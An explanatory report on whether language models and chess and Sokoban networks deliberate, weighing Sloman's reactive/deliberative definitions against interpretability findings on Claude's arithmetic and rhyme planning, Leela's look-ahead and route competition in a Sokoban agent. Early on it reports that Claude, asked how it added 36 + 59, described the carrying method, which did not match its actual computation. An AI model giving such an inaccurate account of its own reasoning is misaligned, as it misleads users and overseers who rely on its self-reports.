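# Where the reactive–deliberative boundary falls in language models that reason in chain of thought

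## What "reactive" and "deliberative" mean, and how a language model computes an answer

Theorists who study the design of minds, both animal and machine, divide mental mechanisms into reactive and deliberative ones. A reactive mechanism responds directly to its input or its own internal state, as when a hand pulls back from a hot plate. A deliberative mechanism builds descriptions of several possibilities and compares them before choosing, as when a chess player thinks through two moves before making one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, are hard to place in either category. They produce text one small piece at a time, computing each piece in a single run through a fixed series of steps, which looks reactive. But they can also write pages of reasoning before answering and use that reasoning as input as they go, which looks deliberative. Researchers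 disagree about what happens inside the single run and about whether the written reasoning (the "chain of thought") determines the answer or only accompanies it.

A small sum shows the difficulty. When a user asks Claude for only the answer to 36 + 59, it writes 95. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full study. The model runs two computations in parallel. One estimates the total, the other finds its exact last digit, and the model combines the results to get 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1, which didn't match the computations they had found.

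If the user asks for the working, the model writes that 6 and 9 make 15, puts down the 5, carries the 1, adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, and answers 95. Each partial result is in the text, where later steps can use it.

The second answer follows a fixed procedure, longhand addition, in which each step follows from the one before. It considers no alternatives, so it is not deliberative. A different question is which two of the numbers 17, 36, 44 and 59 add up to 95. Someone working on paper might try 59 with 17 and get 76, try 59 with 44 and get 103, then try 59 with 36, get 95 and stop. That person is deliberating, because they work out the outcome of each candidate they try and choose based on the outcomes. So a long calculation need not be a deliberation, and whether a short one can be depends on what happens inside it.

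### How a transformer produces text

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network whose workings Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out in a form that makes the flow of information easy to follow. The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector begins the residual stream at that token's position, a running total to which each later part of the network adds its own output:

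final vector = starting vector + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + … + output of the last layer

The vector holds hundreds of numbers in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. What a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so the stream also serves as memory for the length of the run.

A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from one position to another. At every position a head multiplies the stream by learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The better the query at position i matches the key at position j, the larger the weight Aᵢⱼ, and the weights for each position i add up to 1. The head then mixes the values according to those weights,

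rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

passes the result through one more learned matrix, and adds it to the stream at position i. In "36 + 59 =", heads working at the equals sign can fetch both numbers in this way. The heads of a language model look only backwards, at the current token and earlier ones. The other part of the layer, which engineers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron), moves nothing between positions. It transforms the stream at each position separately. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 layers.

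After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, giving a token with score z the probability exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all tokens. This completes one forward pass. A separate, simple procedure then picks the most probable token or, more often, samples one, meaning it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and begins the next pass.

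The software stores the keys and values that every layer computed for earlier positions, so that the heads at a new position can look them up. A later run can therefore use not only the written words but also partial results that the layers computed at earlier positions, even if no word expressed those results.

Much of the dispute depends on a restriction in how information moves between layers. A layer at the new position can retrieve from earlier positions only what the same layer computed there, which in turn depends only on the layers below. The top layers' results can reach the bottom layers only through the token the model writes, which enters at the bottom and passes through every layer again. A longer input gives the heads more to retrieve, but the number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, which limits how many steps can follow one another in a single pass.

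### Reactive, proto-deliberative, deliberative

The most useful definitions for this purpose come from robotics and the philosophy of mind. *The architectural basis of affective states and processes* (Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz, 2005) aims to refine everyday words for mental states by tying them to the kinds of mechanism that make those states possible. In its scheme, a reactive mechanism produces an internal or external response without constructing and comparing alternative possibilities. A deliberative mechanism constructs structured descriptions of possible futures, predictions or explanations, compares them, and selects on that basis. A proto-deliberative mechanism lies between the two: two or more triggered responses compete until one wins, but nothing in the system describes what any of them would lead to.

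Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, describes the mind as layers that probably evolved at different times. The oldest is reactive, highly parallel, and responds automatically to triggers. A later layer does "what if" reasoning about possible futures and forms plans, and a still later one monitors and redirects the other two. Reactions in the oldest layer can be purely internal, as the words "internal or external" in the first definition allow, so one reaction can set off another. A chain of ten such reactions is still reactive if no link weighs one possibility against another. By this standard, both the direct answer to 36 + 59, with its two parallel computations, and the longhand version are reactive.

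Readers from other fields may know "reactive" in a different sense. Andronache and Scheutz complain in *Contention Scheduling* that authors use it for anything from "stateless" to "fast", "non-representational" or "non-deliberative", and that a lot of theory depends on which meaning they intend. Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz explicitly reject "stateless" as a meaning. An animal that snaps at food only when hungry has an internal state that alters its response, but it is still reactive because it compares nothing. Similarly, a transformer's residual stream and stored keys and values hold a great deal of state, but that alone does not make the model deliberative.

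They also give the opposite warning, that every deliberative process is ultimately implemented in reactive mechanisms. An ordinary chess program illustrates this. The processor carries out one instruction after another, none of which evaluates a chess move by itself, but the program as a whole generates moves, works out replies and picks the best move. Sloman explains this in terms of virtual machines, software systems that have parts and causes of their own although they run on physical hardware. He points out that checkmates happen in computers even though nobody can define "checkmate" in the vocabulary of physics.

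Since deliberation consists of reactive steps, a language model could deliberate even if each token is, roughly, the output of a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications. Those multiplications could amount to deliberation within one pass or over the thousands of passes that produce a long text. Whether to credit that deliberation to the model or to some larger system is a separate question. A series of reactive steps, however long, amounts to deliberation only if the steps are arranged so that they represent and compare possibilities.

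Good behaviour does not show whether a system is reactive or deliberative. *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (Sloman, 2004) argues that a suitably evolved or trained system without deliberation can produce the same behaviour as a deliberative one, but needs far more storage for special cases. Language models have very large storage and have trained on much of what people have written, so a correct answer to a familiar puzzle may come from either kind of mechanism.

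Sloman does not think there is a right place to draw the line between reactive and deliberative mechanisms. "Which definitions are correct is a pointless question", he wrote in 2002. A definition is still useful, because once people agree on what a deliberative mechanism does, whether a given machine contains one is a matter of fact. He adds that this fact may be hard to establish, since we can't reliably infer a machine's architecture from its hardware or behaviour.

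### Stricter and looser definitions

Artificial intelligence researchers in the symbolic tradition, who held that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols by rules, drew the line elsewhere. They defined a deliberative agent as one that contains an explicit symbolic model of the world and makes its decisions by logical, or at least "pseudo-logical", reasoning over that model. A transformer fails this test if "explicit" and "symbolic" mean that an engineer can open the program and find the symbols, because its weights and activations are numbers. But this definition depends on the format in which a system holds its information. It would exclude a network that held its plans as vectors, even if the network tried out six plans and chose the best. It would also be hard to apply to the human brain. A definition by function is better for deciding what a language model does.

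Logan (2004), in *Deliberative Architectures*, keeps the demanding part of the symbolic view. He defines deliberation as the explicit consideration of alternative courses of action, both about ends (whether to adopt a goal) and about means. It needs counterfactual internal states, which refer to situations that do not hold or actions that the agent has not carried out, and these states must influence what the agent does. Deliberation produces a description of an action, which the agent may then perform. Logan's example is Shakey, a robot of 1966–1972 that pushed coloured blocks around specially built rooms. Before it moved, Shakey used a planning program and a stored model of the rooms to work out what sequence of actions would achieve its goal.

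Logan also holds that representations of hypothetical situations must have compositional semantics, so that the meaning of the whole follows from the parts and how they are combined. "The knight takes the bishop" and "the bishop takes the knight" have the same parts, but the different arrangement changes the meaning. Compositional descriptions let an agent represent situations it has never met, rather than only those it already has a label for. Sloman wrote that he took "deliberative" to mean choosing between multi-step actions using a formalism of this kind, until he met people who used the word for much simpler selection processes.

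Psychologists' distinction between System 1 and System 2, which Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), is better known than any of these but looser. Many writers on AI have adopted it, calling the single forward pass System 1 and written reasoning System 2. The labels combine speed, effort, conscious attention and rule-following, which need not occur together. A chess program deliberates in Sloman's sense, yet it searches millions of positions in moments without effort or attention. The longhand sum is slow and rule-bound, as System 2 thinking is supposed to be, but it involves no alternatives. The labels may be useful for describing how thinking feels to people, but the question here is whether a machine compared alternatives, and they don't settle that.

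### What probes and interventions can show

If behaviour is a poor guide, researchers have to look inside the model. One of the two main tools for doing this with a transformer is a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some piece of information from a network's internal activity. For example, a researcher might record the residual stream while a model works on the puzzle about 95, and train a probe to predict from it whether the model will choose 36. If the probe succeeds on examples it has not seen, the information is in the residual stream, but the model may not use it. A network's activity contains many by-products, and a powerful probe may even compute the answer from the raw input that the stream still carries.

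An intervention tests whether a model uses a piece of information. The researcher changes an internal activation, leaves everything else alone and observes whether the output changes as expected. Anthropic did this with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the team replaced the internal activity for Texas with that for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the replaced activity must have been contributing to the answer. Interventions can also mislead. An overly strong change may push the network into a state that never arises in normal use, in which case the result is weak evidence about how the network normally works. It is also easier to show that a piece of information matters than to show what role it plays. The Dallas experiment shows that the model used an intermediate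 step, but gives no evidence that it weighed Texas against any alternative.

Anthropic says that even on short, simple prompts its method captured only a fraction of the computation, that some of what it showed might be an artefact of the tools, and that a prompt of a few dozen words took a researcher hours of work. Finding no comparison of alternatives in such a study is weaker evidence than finding one, because the comparison may have taken place in the part of the computation the method didn't capture.

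### Five criteria

From the definitions one can draw up a list of what a deliberating system has to do:

1. represent possibilities;
2. compare alternatives;
3. build structures to suit the task;
4. keep them in a temporary store;
5. continue as long as the problem needs.

The first four follow Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz. The last, which is open to dispute, is added here because a forward pass performs a fixed amount of computation. A system may meet some of these and not others, and may meet any of them to varying degrees.

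Representing possibilities is the core of "what if" reasoning and of Logan's counterfactual states. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, adds that information about what might be the case has to be "encapsulated", held in a special mode that blocks its normal uses, or else the agent would act on every idea that crossed its mind. Evidence that a transformer represents possibilities would be internal activity that stands for something not yet actual, such as a later move in a game or a word several places ahead, together with an intervention showing that the present output depends on it. A very refined description of the current input would not be enough. Such evidence would show that the network looks ahead, but not that it chooses between options, because a network that always aims at one target represents a possibility without comparing it with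 others.

Comparison requires at least two represented possibilities, a process that evaluates them, and a selection based on that evaluation. In a convincing experiment, a researcher would find two candidates in the model's activity, together or in sequence, then change the model's evaluation of one, for instance by altering its predicted outcome, and see the choice change accordingly. Deleting the winning candidate and finding that another replaces it would be weaker evidence. That result is equally consistent with deliberation and with a process in which responses compete on strength alone and the next strongest takes over.

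The demand for structures built to suit the task comes from the requirement of compositional semantics. Sloman contrasts systems that can describe objects with parts and changing relationships with systems that hold information only in changing numerical values, and he puts most neural networks in the second group. Read strictly, this would exclude transformers because of their format, as the symbolic definition does. One reason against the strict reading is that, as Elhage and colleagues explain, different layers can write different information into separate subspaces of the residual stream, so a single vector may hold several items at once, and attention can link items at different positions. Experiments are needed to determine whether these amount to structured descriptions. If a researcher could swap one component, such as which piece captures, and get the consequences appropriate to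 the new combination, that would be evidence that they do, especially if the training data could not have supplied the combination. It would be evidence against this if the model succeeded only on arrangements in its training data.

A deliberative system needs a temporary store because it has to hold alternatives to compare them. Sloman calls this store a temporary workspace, and expects an animal's awareness of possible events to vary with the workspace's size and sophistication. A transformer can store information in the residual stream, in the cached keys and values, and in the text itself. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints of memory management, in which some neurons and attention heads clear parts of the stream that earlier layers had filled. But having storage doesn't show that a model has the kind of store deliberation needs. We would also need to show that the store holds the alternatives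 under consideration, that later steps read them from it, and that the system can replace them when the task changes.

Another criterion is whether the process can take more steps when a problem is harder. Someone looking for two numbers among four that add up to 95 has at most six pairs to try. With forty numbers there are 780, and the same general method takes longer. Logan counts it as an advantage of deliberation that one can program a general procedure for a whole class of problems, and in the route planning he describes, a plan can be a sequence of any length. A forward pass can't be extended this way because it has a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes can add steps for as long as its context allows. Evidence on this criterion would be that the model takes more steps on harder problems, with each step using the result of the last, and that cutting off the extra steps makes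 its answers less accurate.

The requirement on length may be too strict. A juror who must vote by five o'clock still deliberates, and so does a chess program set to look exactly four moves ahead. Every physical system has some limit, and none of Sloman's definitions mentions unlimited time. However, the juror and the program stop because of an outside limit and could continue with the same method if it were lifted, whereas a network with a fixed number of layers has no further steps to take. The objection still seems strong enough that a system should not lose the name "deliberative" for failing on length alone. A pass that represented, structured, stored and compared several options would be deliberating within narrow bounds. The criterion remains useful because it marks the clearest difference between one pass and many.

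### Competition among candidate next tokens

At the end of every forward pass, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, the softmax normalizes the scores against one another, and one token is selected. Sloman used the term "proto-deliberative" for components that evaluate two possible actions and select one, though he knew of researchers who would call any such component deliberative. His example was a neural network with a "winner-takes-all" rule, which is very close to the final step of a transformer.

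His reason also applies to language models. The softmax receives only a score for each candidate token, with no description of the sentence that would follow if the model wrote it. It therefore can't compare the consequences of choosing different tokens. Andronache and Scheutz identify the same limitation in contention scheduling, a model of how people carry out routine actions such as making coffee. In this model, each possible action has an activation level, and an action goes ahead when its level rises high enough. If the milk spills during pouring, the remaining steps still proceed, even though they can no longer produce the drink. In a language model, random sampling further weakens the link between a token's merit and its selection, because it sometimes picks a token with a low score.

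A model's layers could produce the same token scores in different ways. Suppose a model has to finish the sentence "The two numbers that add up to 95 are 59 and", and gives 36 a high score and 17 and 44 low ones. The layers may have added each candidate to 59, compared the totals with 95 and raised the score of the number that fitted. Or 36 may have scored highest because 59, 36 and 95 had appeared together often enough in training. Only the first process would involve deliberation, and it would have taken place in the layers, before the tokens' final scores were compared.

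## A chess network that represents its own future moves

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through sequences of moves. The network guides the search towards promising moves. The part of the network that proposes moves, called the policy network, can also play without search. Given a position, it outputs a probability for every legal move after a single pass through its 15 layers. A bot that played this way reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far beyond most amateurs. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network looks ahead internally or relies on rules of thumb about the current position, such as favouring knight moves that attack two pieces at once.

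The policy network is a transformer that uses the 64 squares of the board in place of tokens. Each square has its own residual stream, and attention heads carry information between squares in any direction. The final score of a move depends only on the vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

### Why chess gives a cleaner test than language

In a tactical chess position, an engine can work out the best move, the best reply and the best follow-up, so researchers know in advance which future a system that looks ahead should represent. A sentence usually has many acceptable continuations, and even a rhyme planned in advance leaves most of the line open, so researchers studying language have to guess which later words to look for. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, adds that chess moves can be judged precisely,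 whereas what counts as correct for a language model is often ambiguous.

Lookahead is also easier to find in chess because each move involves particular squares. If the network represents a future rook move to h4, the obvious place to look is the vector for h4. The policy network produces no intermediate output between receiving the position and choosing a move, so any lookahead must happen within a single forward pass.

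The same features make chess a poor guide to how common lookahead is elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that lookahead may be unusually useful in chess.

### How the researchers chose the positions

Jenner and colleagues filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles down to about 22,500. Each puzzle in the original set had one winning move and a known best line at least three moves long, counting both sides' moves. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the solver's moves more than 10% probability, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve it. They kept only those remaining puzzles in which Leela gave each of the solver's moves at least 50% and the small network gave the opponent's reply a fairly high probability.

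In one of them, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The first move loses material, but it wins because of the later rook move to h4, a square the knight never occupies.

Because of this selection, the results cover only hard tactical positions that Leela solves, and they don't show how it chooses an ordinary quiet move. The filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. Most of the effects below were much weaker in the other 17% of the chosen puzzles.

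### Three lines of evidence

The first experiment used activation patching. The team made a small change to a position, such as adding a pawn, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activity at one square and one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how far the correct move's log odds fell. The log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. The team chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the small network, so that the test would detect something subtler than an obvious threat.

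In the knight puzzle, the altered square was h6. Patching had the largest effect at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in the middle layers, and at g6 in the late layers. So information the network needed for its first move was on the checkmating square, h4, before it was on the knight's destination, g6. The same pattern held across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

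The second line of evidence comes from an attention head in layer 12 that often carried information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first, which in the knight puzzle would be from h4 to g6. Setting the single attention weight linking those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In most puzzles, however, the network did not depend so heavily on this route.

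Other heads seem to work out the consequences of future moves. Of the network's 360 heads, 78 have attention patterns that follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's landing square in the heads that matched the piece making that move. For instance, if the third move put a rook on h4, the rook heads could no longer pass information from h4 to other squares. The log odds of the best first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads that matched a different type of piece had little effect.

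For the third line of evidence, the team trained a probe to find the solver's next move but one, the third in the line. The probe starts from the first move's landing square and gives every square y on the board a score,

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁) + c,

where h_y is the network's vector at square y, h₁ is the vector at the first landing square, and the probe learns the matrices U and V and the constant c. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe picked the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, against 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. That high figure depends partly on the selection, because the puzzles have a single best line and Leela solves all of them. The first two experiments show that the network also uses information stored in the same place.

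Together, these results are good evidence that the network represents possibilities, the first of the five criteria. Each result concerns a single line of play, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares that line with others.

### Planning or pattern matching?

Cruz extended the experiments to longer lines and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The behaviour depended heavily on the type of position. The layer-12 head mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and checkmate was near. A different head mattered more in positions without a checkmate. In some groups of three-move puzzles, no single head mattered much.

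The network also used information about the fifth move in most groups of longer puzzles. The seventh move had only a small effect and seemed close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks. The layer-12 head responded to similar patterns whether they occurred at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. We wouldn't expect this reuse if the network had a separate rule for each number of moves ahead.

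Cruz could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The network reuses one mechanism at different depths, which is evidence of planning, but it also has specialised heads for particular tactics, which points to pattern matching. The two are compatible if deliberation consists of reactive steps, since a head that recognises a pattern can be part of a process that evaluates a future move. Cruz suggests testing the network on positions unlike any in training, or on chess with slightly changed rules, which could show whether the whole process is general.

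### Does the network weigh rival lines?

Cruz also looked for positions in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to the first move of each of two lines, A and B. The first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares, and neither line could end in checkmate. Only about 600 of four million puzzles qualified. Corrupting the landing square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A's first move, and the same held with A and B swapped. This comes close to the test for comparison set out earlier, but the evidence is modest because the effects were fairly small and varied with the type of position, and the groups reported contained between 36 and 111 puzzles.

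Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a newer Leela network. They broke its activity down into features, patterns that often have a recognisable chess meaning, and found the 100 that most affected each of its top two moves. On average, the two moves shared only 7% of the combined set. Features behind one move also affected each other more strongly than they affected features behind the other move. The network therefore seems to compute its candidate moves in parallel and mostly independently. This separation could come from looking ahead along two lines of play or from applying two separate sets of rules of thumb.

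A single position from the same study gives a more direct test. White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, because Black's rook does not defend that pawn. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind another capture at 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature for "defended by the opponent's rook" onto h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. Changing information relevant to the move's outcome therefore changed its probability relative to the other moves. But the feature described the current board, and a system that reliably checked the result of every move would have ranked the immediate checkmate first, which the network did not do.

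If the network compares moves at all, it most likely does so at the end of the forward pass, where the softmax normalizes their scores against one another, but that alone would be only proto-deliberative. Cruz's result suggests something more in some positions, where a move's score depends partly on what would happen two moves later.

Lookahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would choose if its later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which this gave the right move at a middle or late layer but the final output was wrong. When they repeated the lookahead experiments on these puzzles, the future moves of the correct line were still represented and still affected the output, though somewhat less. Most of the lost solutions were sacrifices, and the network usually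 replaced them with quiet moves.

The researchers traced this largely to a preference for safe play in the late layers. When they pushed the network's activity against that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A deliberating player may also have good reason to prefer safety, but that doesn't seem to explain these cases, because the network's own estimate of the winning chances favoured the correct move in 97% of them when it was given the positions after both moves.

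### Storing the results of search in advance

Leela's training explains why a network with no search program attached might look ahead. During training, a search program explores each position and visits promising moves more often than poor ones. If it visits move a N(a) times, the policy network's target for that move is

π(a) = N(a) / Σ_b N(b),

and training adjusts the weights to minimise −Σ_a π(a) ln p(a), where p(a) is the probability the network gives the move. Over many positions, the network learns to predict in a single pass what the search would have preferred. This is amortized planning: the expensive search happens in training, and the network uses its stored results when it plays.

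A network might store the results by learning which moves usually go with certain arrangements of pieces, or by learning a short internal procedure that works out part of a line. Leela seems to do some of both. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and they chose to judge planning by behaviour. Under this report's definitions, whether such a network plans depends on what it computes when it plays.

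Search at run time still has an advantage because it can keep going. When Sandmann and colleagues turned Leela's search back on and gave it enough time, it recovered the solutions that the policy network had lost. The complete engine clearly deliberates, as an ordinary chess program does. Sandmann and colleagues see a parallel in reasoning models, where the language model guides a search through possible chains of thought and reinforcement learning trains the successful ones back into its weights.

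### Agents that improve their plans when given time

Guez and colleagues also built a network that learned to plan only from rewards for its actions, without imitating a search algorithm. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network runs its three layers three times before each action and keeps its internal state between actions, so it can continue working on a plan from one action to the next. Some looped language models reuse their layers in a similar way.

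Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on an agent's internal activity to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent sometimes dropped a blocked route for a longer one that worked. To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route and altered the internal activity to favour the long one. At the most responsive layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of trials. With the same method, it pushed a box along the long route in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% for random changes of similar size.

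When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before acting, its plans predicted its actions more accurately. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that waiting six steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. It also reports that the agent often gains time by walking in circles before it touches a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The agent's plans were worse than usual when these circles began and improved faster than usual while they lasted. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

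The 2024 study found no sign that the agent held rival plans at the same time, but *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) did. It traced the plans to particular parts of the network's state, where strong activity at a square means "push the box this way from here". Learned connections extend a route one square at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases it. If two routes remain for the same box, they suppress each other until the stronger one wins. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first and one soon took over. When the researchers cut the connections that carry this suppression, both stayed active.

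This contest resembles the winner-takes-all networks that Sloman called proto-deliberative, except that here representations of whole routes compete, and their strength depends partly on whether the route reaches a target or hits a wall. This evaluation is crude because the network has no measure of a route's length, and shorter routes tend to win mainly because they connect sooner.

### How the two networks fare on the five criteria

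| Criterion | Leela's policy network | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| Represents possibilities | Yes, in hard tactical positions | Yes |
| Compares alternatives | Probably, in some positions | Yes, in a simple form |
| Builds structures to suit the task | Partly | Yes |
| Keeps them in a temporary store | Yes, for one pass | Yes, from one action to the next |
| Continues as long as the problem needs | No | Within limits |

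Leela gets "partly" on building structures because it can apply the same piece-movement heads to different squares and depths, but nobody has shown that it can assemble whatever line a position requires. The Sokoban agent joins single pushes into routes for levels it has never seen, and Bush and colleagues observed it replanning when walls appeared or disappeared, although walls never changed in training.

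Both networks store possible moves, but for different lengths of time. Leela's residual stream holds a future move only until the forward pass ends, and the network starts afresh at the next position. The Sokoban agent relies on memory carried over from earlier steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) erased what the route-holding parts of its state had kept from the previous step, the share of levels it solved dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other parts.

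Leela and the Sokoban agent differ most clearly in how long they can compute. Leela uses 15 layers for every position, however hard. The Sokoban agent can take more steps when its plan is poor, but this helps only up to a point. In 2024 experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, its success rate fell slightly when it waited more than 16 steps. They also adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved them on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, no matter how long it waited.

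## A rhyme chosen before the line is written

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found internal activity for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model picked "rabbit" first and then wrote a line that leads to it. They had expected it to improvise, writing "His hunger was like a starving" and only then choosing a word that made sense and rhymed.

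### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

The evidence starts with an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal activity that led a model to a particular output token. Single neurons can be hard to interpret, so the team trained a substitute for the model's MLPs made of 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. The graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how strongly each one raised or lowered the others. Because the graph describes the substitute rather than Claude itself, it only suggests a mechanism, which the researchers then test by changing the same features in Claude.

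The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token at the end of the first line. The word "it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the second line. A second graph, for the word "like", showed the "rabbit" features also promoting features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". So the planned ending helped determine a word three words earlier.

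The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

### Changing the planned word

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line dropped the comparison, which confirms that the planned word shapes the middle of the line as well as its end.

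They also took a feature for "green" from a separate poem and activated it at the line break. When they injected "green" or "rabbit" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line ending in "gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One injection of "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the word's meaning as well as its form.

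In the carrot couplet, the team tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" at each token in turn, but this changed the ending only at the newline. If the intervention were just a crude push towards "green", it should have worked best right before the last word, where the model is about to choose it. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the original study doesn't give the strength of its interventions, so it is hard to judge how far they pushed the model from its normal state. Researchers have since used another tool, the Jacobian lens, to swap a planned rhyme in Claude.

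### Do the candidates compete, or does something compare them?

"Rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same token, so the model represents two possible endings at once, which meets the first criterion for deliberation. But the published graph shows only that the rhyming sounds support each candidate and that each candidate later supports its own word. It doesn't show the model representing the line each ending would produce, or comparing the two lines.

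The switch to "habit" doesn't decide the matter, because the runner-up could have taken over in either kind of process.

The injections of "green" are more informative. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", yet the model wrote a whole line leading up to it. A process that checked whether each candidate fit the couplet should have rejected it. Perhaps the injection was strong enough to override such a check. Or the only check may come earlier, when the rhyming sounds activate some words and not others, in which case the injection bypassed it. Either way, there is no sign of a step that evaluates candidates once they are active.

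On this evidence, the choice of rhyme is proto-deliberative. It would look deliberative if researchers could make the model choose "habit" instead of "rabbit" by changing its estimate of how a line ending in "rabbit" would turn out.

After the model chooses the rhyme, its processing is more like planning in the everyday sense, because a represented goal determines the steps towards it. But deliberating about means, in Logan's sense, would involve alternatives, and the graph for "like" shows only one route to "rabbit".

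### A plan that lasts from one pass to the next

Claude needs at least one forward pass for each of the seven words in the second line. The features for the planned words are active only at the newline token, so attention heads in later passes retrieve the plan from the keys and values stored there instead of recomputing it. The plan therefore outlasts the pass that produced it, although no written word expresses it until the end of the line. Describing the model as a series of separate reactions linked only by the text would leave out this stored plan.

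In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of retrieval in Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They steered the model by adding a vector, the average difference between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, to its residual stream. After a line ending in "brick", the unsteered model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered at the newline towards words that rhyme with "pain", "sun and rain" became more likely than "every trick".

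Two attention heads produced most of the steering's effect. They attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but affected the output only at certain points, usually late in the second line. When the researchers removed the steering but set the outputs of only these two heads to what they would have been with it, this reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering's effect on the next token in four couplets.

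This storage partly meets the fourth criterion, a temporary store that later steps read from. Claude's store holds both "rabbit" and "habit", so the choice may not be final at the line break. Once the model has written "like a starving", "habit" is a poor ending, and a later pass could choose between the two words. But none of these experiments shows a later pass revising the plan, as the Sokoban agent did when it dropped a blocked route for a longer one.

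### A test for planning and improvisation

One couplet can't show how often models plan. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, devised a test that researchers can apply to other models and tasks. Suppose a model is about to write one token and may already be planning a later one. The test counts this as planning if some internal feature meets two conditions:

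1. The feature points to the later token, meaning that the token is among those whose scores it raises most directly.
2. Suppressing the feature changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

If a feature points to the token but affects it only just before the model writes it, the researchers count that as improvisation. They excluded cases in which the planned token was already in the prompt or suppressing the feature produced nonsense.

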